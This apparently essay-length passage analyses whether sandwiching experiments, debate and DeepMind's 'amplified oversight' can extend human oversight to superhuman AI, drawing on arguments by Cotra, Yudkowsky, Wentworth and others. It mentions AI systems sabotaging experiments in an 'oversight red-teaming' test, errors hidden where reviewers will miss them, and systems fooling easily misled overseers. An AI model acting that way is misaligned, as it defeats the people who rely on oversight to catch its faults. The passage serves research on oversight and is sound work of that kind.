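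But more time helps only if people can turn it into understanding. Roycroft spent months on one chess ending and only partly mastered it. In an obfuscated argument, extra hours may hardly help a reviewer find the one false step among millions. Shlegeris is probably right about most of what people will have to review in the next few years, but his argument doesn't cover a system whose important decisions people couldn't assess however long they took.

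### Extrapolating from teachable gaps

Both Cotra's argument and the induction proposed in the comment on Hubinger's essay extend a trend beyond the cases anyone has tested. Whether that is reasonable depends on what researchers measure. Suppose they try a method on novices who are one, three and five years of study away from expertise, and it closes 80%, 75% and 70% of the gap. The decline is gentle, so one might expect the method to close a good part of a gap many more years wide. The trend gives no estimate for a skill beyond human reach, however, because no number of years of study would be enough to acquire it.

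A different scale might cover both cases if researchers measured how much a debate judge has to read and work through to settle the decisive point. A doctor's diagnosis and a superhuman program's Go move could both be measured this way, although the first skill is teachable and the second may not be. If this measure predicted success in many experiments, and the judges' years of training added nothing to the prediction, extrapolation would be much safer. Nobody has done this, but there is a hint from the debates about code and puzzles that it might work, since a critic could point to a single failing case.

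Even on the right scale, the trend may not be a straight line. Engels assumes that a player's rating in an oversight game rises steadily with general ability only over a middle range. The rating is flat below that range, where the player is too weak for extra ability to help, and above it, where the player has mastered the task. Measurements from the middle range don't show where the flat parts begin. Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell, whose 2019 work Recchia and colleagues describe as a forerunner of sandwiching, suggested that debate may help judges only if they are above some minimum level of ability.

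In the induction's favor, no overseer has to supervise a system vastly more capable than itself, and each new model can contribute more work to oversight than the last. But the induction also needs every step to succeed. If each step has an independent 95% chance of success, the chance that 20 steps all succeed is only 36%, and at 99% per step it is 82%. Sandwiching experiments with human experts can estimate the chance for the early steps, but applying that estimate to later steps assumes they don't get harder.

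A few studies have already tested capabilities beyond those of the best humans. They used leading specialists in place of novices and got the correct answers from a source other than a human expert. Chess grandmasters and eye doctors learned something no human had known, but nobody could work out what to teach about identifying race from chest X-rays. All of these tasks had definite answers, so the studies are weak evidence about tasks without them.

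Researchers could also look for a sudden drop using intermediate cases, such as the questions spanning several specialties that Yin and colleagues study.

Researchers could also plant errors themselves, so that they know the right answer without needing an expert. *Comprehension Audits* describes a proposal by Chan and colleagues called *oversight red-teaming*, in which a company directs an AI to sabotage experiments and checks whether its oversight catches the sabotage. However, the company's staff may think only of faults that people can understand. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, warns that errors in AI-generated safety research may not resemble human mistakes, and that training will concentrate them among the kinds reviewers are least likely to catch. A method that finds every planted error could still miss those.

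### Objections to the analogy

In comments on a draft of Cotra's proposal, Yudkowsky thought her argument for going beyond sandwiching needed very careful hedging. He asked what other conditions had held in the experiments. For instance, the model might have been too weak to understand human psychology in detail, or training might have put only slight pressure on it to find answers that people would approve. A method could depend on such conditions without anyone realizing it, so he wanted researchers to list them whenever they reported a success.

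His examples concern other differences between today's models and superhuman ones, but the teachable gap belongs with them. Nearly every sandwiching experiment has had a teachable gap, so the results can't show what would happen without one. Cotra's requirement that a method work in many subjects doesn't solve this problem, because people teach one another medicine, law and programming.

Yudkowsky also thought the proposal combined two different projects. One was to get GPT-3 to share what it had picked up about health from its training text. The other, which he considered much more ambitious, was to make a system perform better, in a certain sense, than the data it had learned from. He wrote that the solutions might be related but the problems looked different. Only the first project is necessarily about knowledge that people already have, so success at it could be weak evidence about the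 second. Cotra answered that there was room for both kinds of work.

He did see a use for sandwiching that doesn't depend on teaching. Researchers could try to build a system that doesn't fool people who are easily misled, then have people who are harder to fool check whether they succeeded. This works only while the system is too weak to fool the second group, and only if the researchers don't make too many attempts. The experts must be better than the model at telling when someone is being misled, though they don't need the model's knowledge.

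Hubinger, who commented on the same draft, would have preferred direct work on universality, Christiano's term for an overseer that knows everything the model knows. He worried that a project to get good medical advice from GPT-3 would consist mostly of engineering specific to medicine, which would teach researchers little about other systems. Cotra replied that a project aimed only at making models honest might end up correcting errors that people could already see. She thought the interesting part was getting a model to add to what people could do. Hubinger found this persuasive, though he still wondered whether there was a better way to frame the work.

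Both critics wanted more research into what happens inside models. Yudkowsky said that GPT-3 clearly contained medical knowledge, and complained that nobody knew where it was or how to make the model use it. If people could read the knowledge directly, they would depend less on an analogy with novices and experts. Cotra doubted that tools for reading it would scale to situations where people don't understand the concepts a model is using, a concern that applies to any gap no human can close. Finding a concept inside a model, as Schut and colleagues did with AlphaZero, is only the first step in understanding it.

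Wentworth disputed the first step of the inference, the claim that novices can succeed. His example, a contract that a business owner and a lawyer write together, involves only teachable knowledge. He had seen a similar failure at technology companies, where a product designer who could program did far better than a designer working with an engineer. He estimated an 80% chance that, without a major conceptual advance, nobody could solve the sandwiching problem in a way that carried over between subjects. If he is right, the missing expert is a secondary problem, because the methods will fail before the lack of an expert matters.

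Rohin Shah, another safety researcher, replied that the owner could study law for a year and then write a good contract. That is too much work for one contract, but a very large team of AI copies of the owner might do the equivalent work. The first half of this reply assumes the gap is teachable, since a year of study helps only if the knowledge already exists. Shah later generalized the claim to the hope that a large team of non-experts could together match an expert. If no one has mastered the subject, the team would also have to do the original research.

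Another commenter thought Wentworth was too pessimistic about the physical sciences, arguing that a model would struggle to invent a room-temperature superconductor that looked good to people but didn't work, because a laboratory can test it. That is a fair reply where such a test exists, even for discoveries no human could have made. But people have to know what to test for. Wentworth's example was a design for a fusion power plant, whose owners might not think to ask whether someone could turn it into a bomb. An expert grading a sandwiching experiment would probably notice that omission, but no grader would notice a danger that depended on physics nobody knew.

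Much of this comes from a disagreement about what kind of evidence is good enough. Cotra thought Christiano's project would probably be impossible, because he tends to assume that a method is unsafe unless there is an argument in advance that it is safe. She expected something less strict to work because of how models turn out in practice. Hubinger agreed that Christiano's goal was probably impossible, but thought people would learn a lot by finding out how much of it they could achieve. By Christiano's standard, no number of successful sandwiching experiments would be enough by itself.

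### An overseer who understands everything

Google DeepMind's 2025 plan for AI safety uses the term *amplified oversight* for methods that let people judge the outputs of superhuman systems. Its target, which doesn't mention experts, is feedback as good as a human could give if they understood all of the system's reasons for each output and had unlimited ability to reflect on the decision. Those reasons include any that the system can't put into words, such as habits of judgment it acquired in training.

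The plan gives the example of a legal contract several thousand pages long. Expert lawyers would need a very long time to check it, but if a second AI pointed out a flaw in a few lines, a person could quickly judge whether the flaw was real. The feedback has a clear target here because, given enough years, a lawyer could understand the whole contract, and the feedback should match what that lawyer would say.

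If no human could understand the system's reasons, the target refers to the judgment of someone who couldn't exist. One could imagine a person with a larger memory and new concepts, but it isn't clear what else about that person would change. In the sea wall example, someone who could grasp everything a superhuman system had considered might also come to care about different things from the city's residents. Two such people might disagree, and DeepMind's definition doesn't specify whose judgment would count.

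This doesn't matter for some questions, such as whether a proof is valid or a chess position is winning. Any such person would agree on the answer, and people can find it by running a proof checker or playing the game to the end. The target is the quality of the feedback, so an overseer can meet it without understanding the system's reasons. This supports the analogy, because novices in a sandwiching experiment also try to reach an expert's verdict without becoming experts. For the sea wall, however, nobody could tell whether the feedback had met the target, whereas a sandwiching experiment uses the expert's verdict in place of the ideal one.

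DeepMind's researchers acknowledge much of this difficulty. They write that hiding a text from a judge leaves the judge's ability to reason intact, whereas a future system may also be better than people at reasoning and persuasion. A weaker model used as a judge may reason too poorly to follow the arguments, or may differ from the stronger model in ways unlike those in which people will differ from a superhuman system. The researchers also recognize that some conclusions may have no short justification because they rest on statistical patterns or on concepts the system learned from experience. They say that oversight methods should be able to account for such reasons but don't offer a way to do it.

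In a discussion of the plan, one critic wrote that no experiment on current systems could show that debate would work on much more capable ones, because there was no reason to expect the measured trends to continue. A researcher who helped write the plan replied that the case for debate doesn't rest on experiments alone. Theorems show that honesty is a winning strategy in certain debates if the debaters are capable enough, even if they don't want to find the truth. Unlike a trend, such a proof can cover cases beyond human ability. But the researcher granted that what models learn in training may differ from the best strategy in theory. The theorems also require a judge who can rule correctly on the last claim.

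The plan also leaves the new risks of superintelligence for later work. It covers systems that match or exceed the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. At the 99th percentile, about one skilled adult in a hundred could still match the system on a typical task, so researchers could find experts to grade the results.
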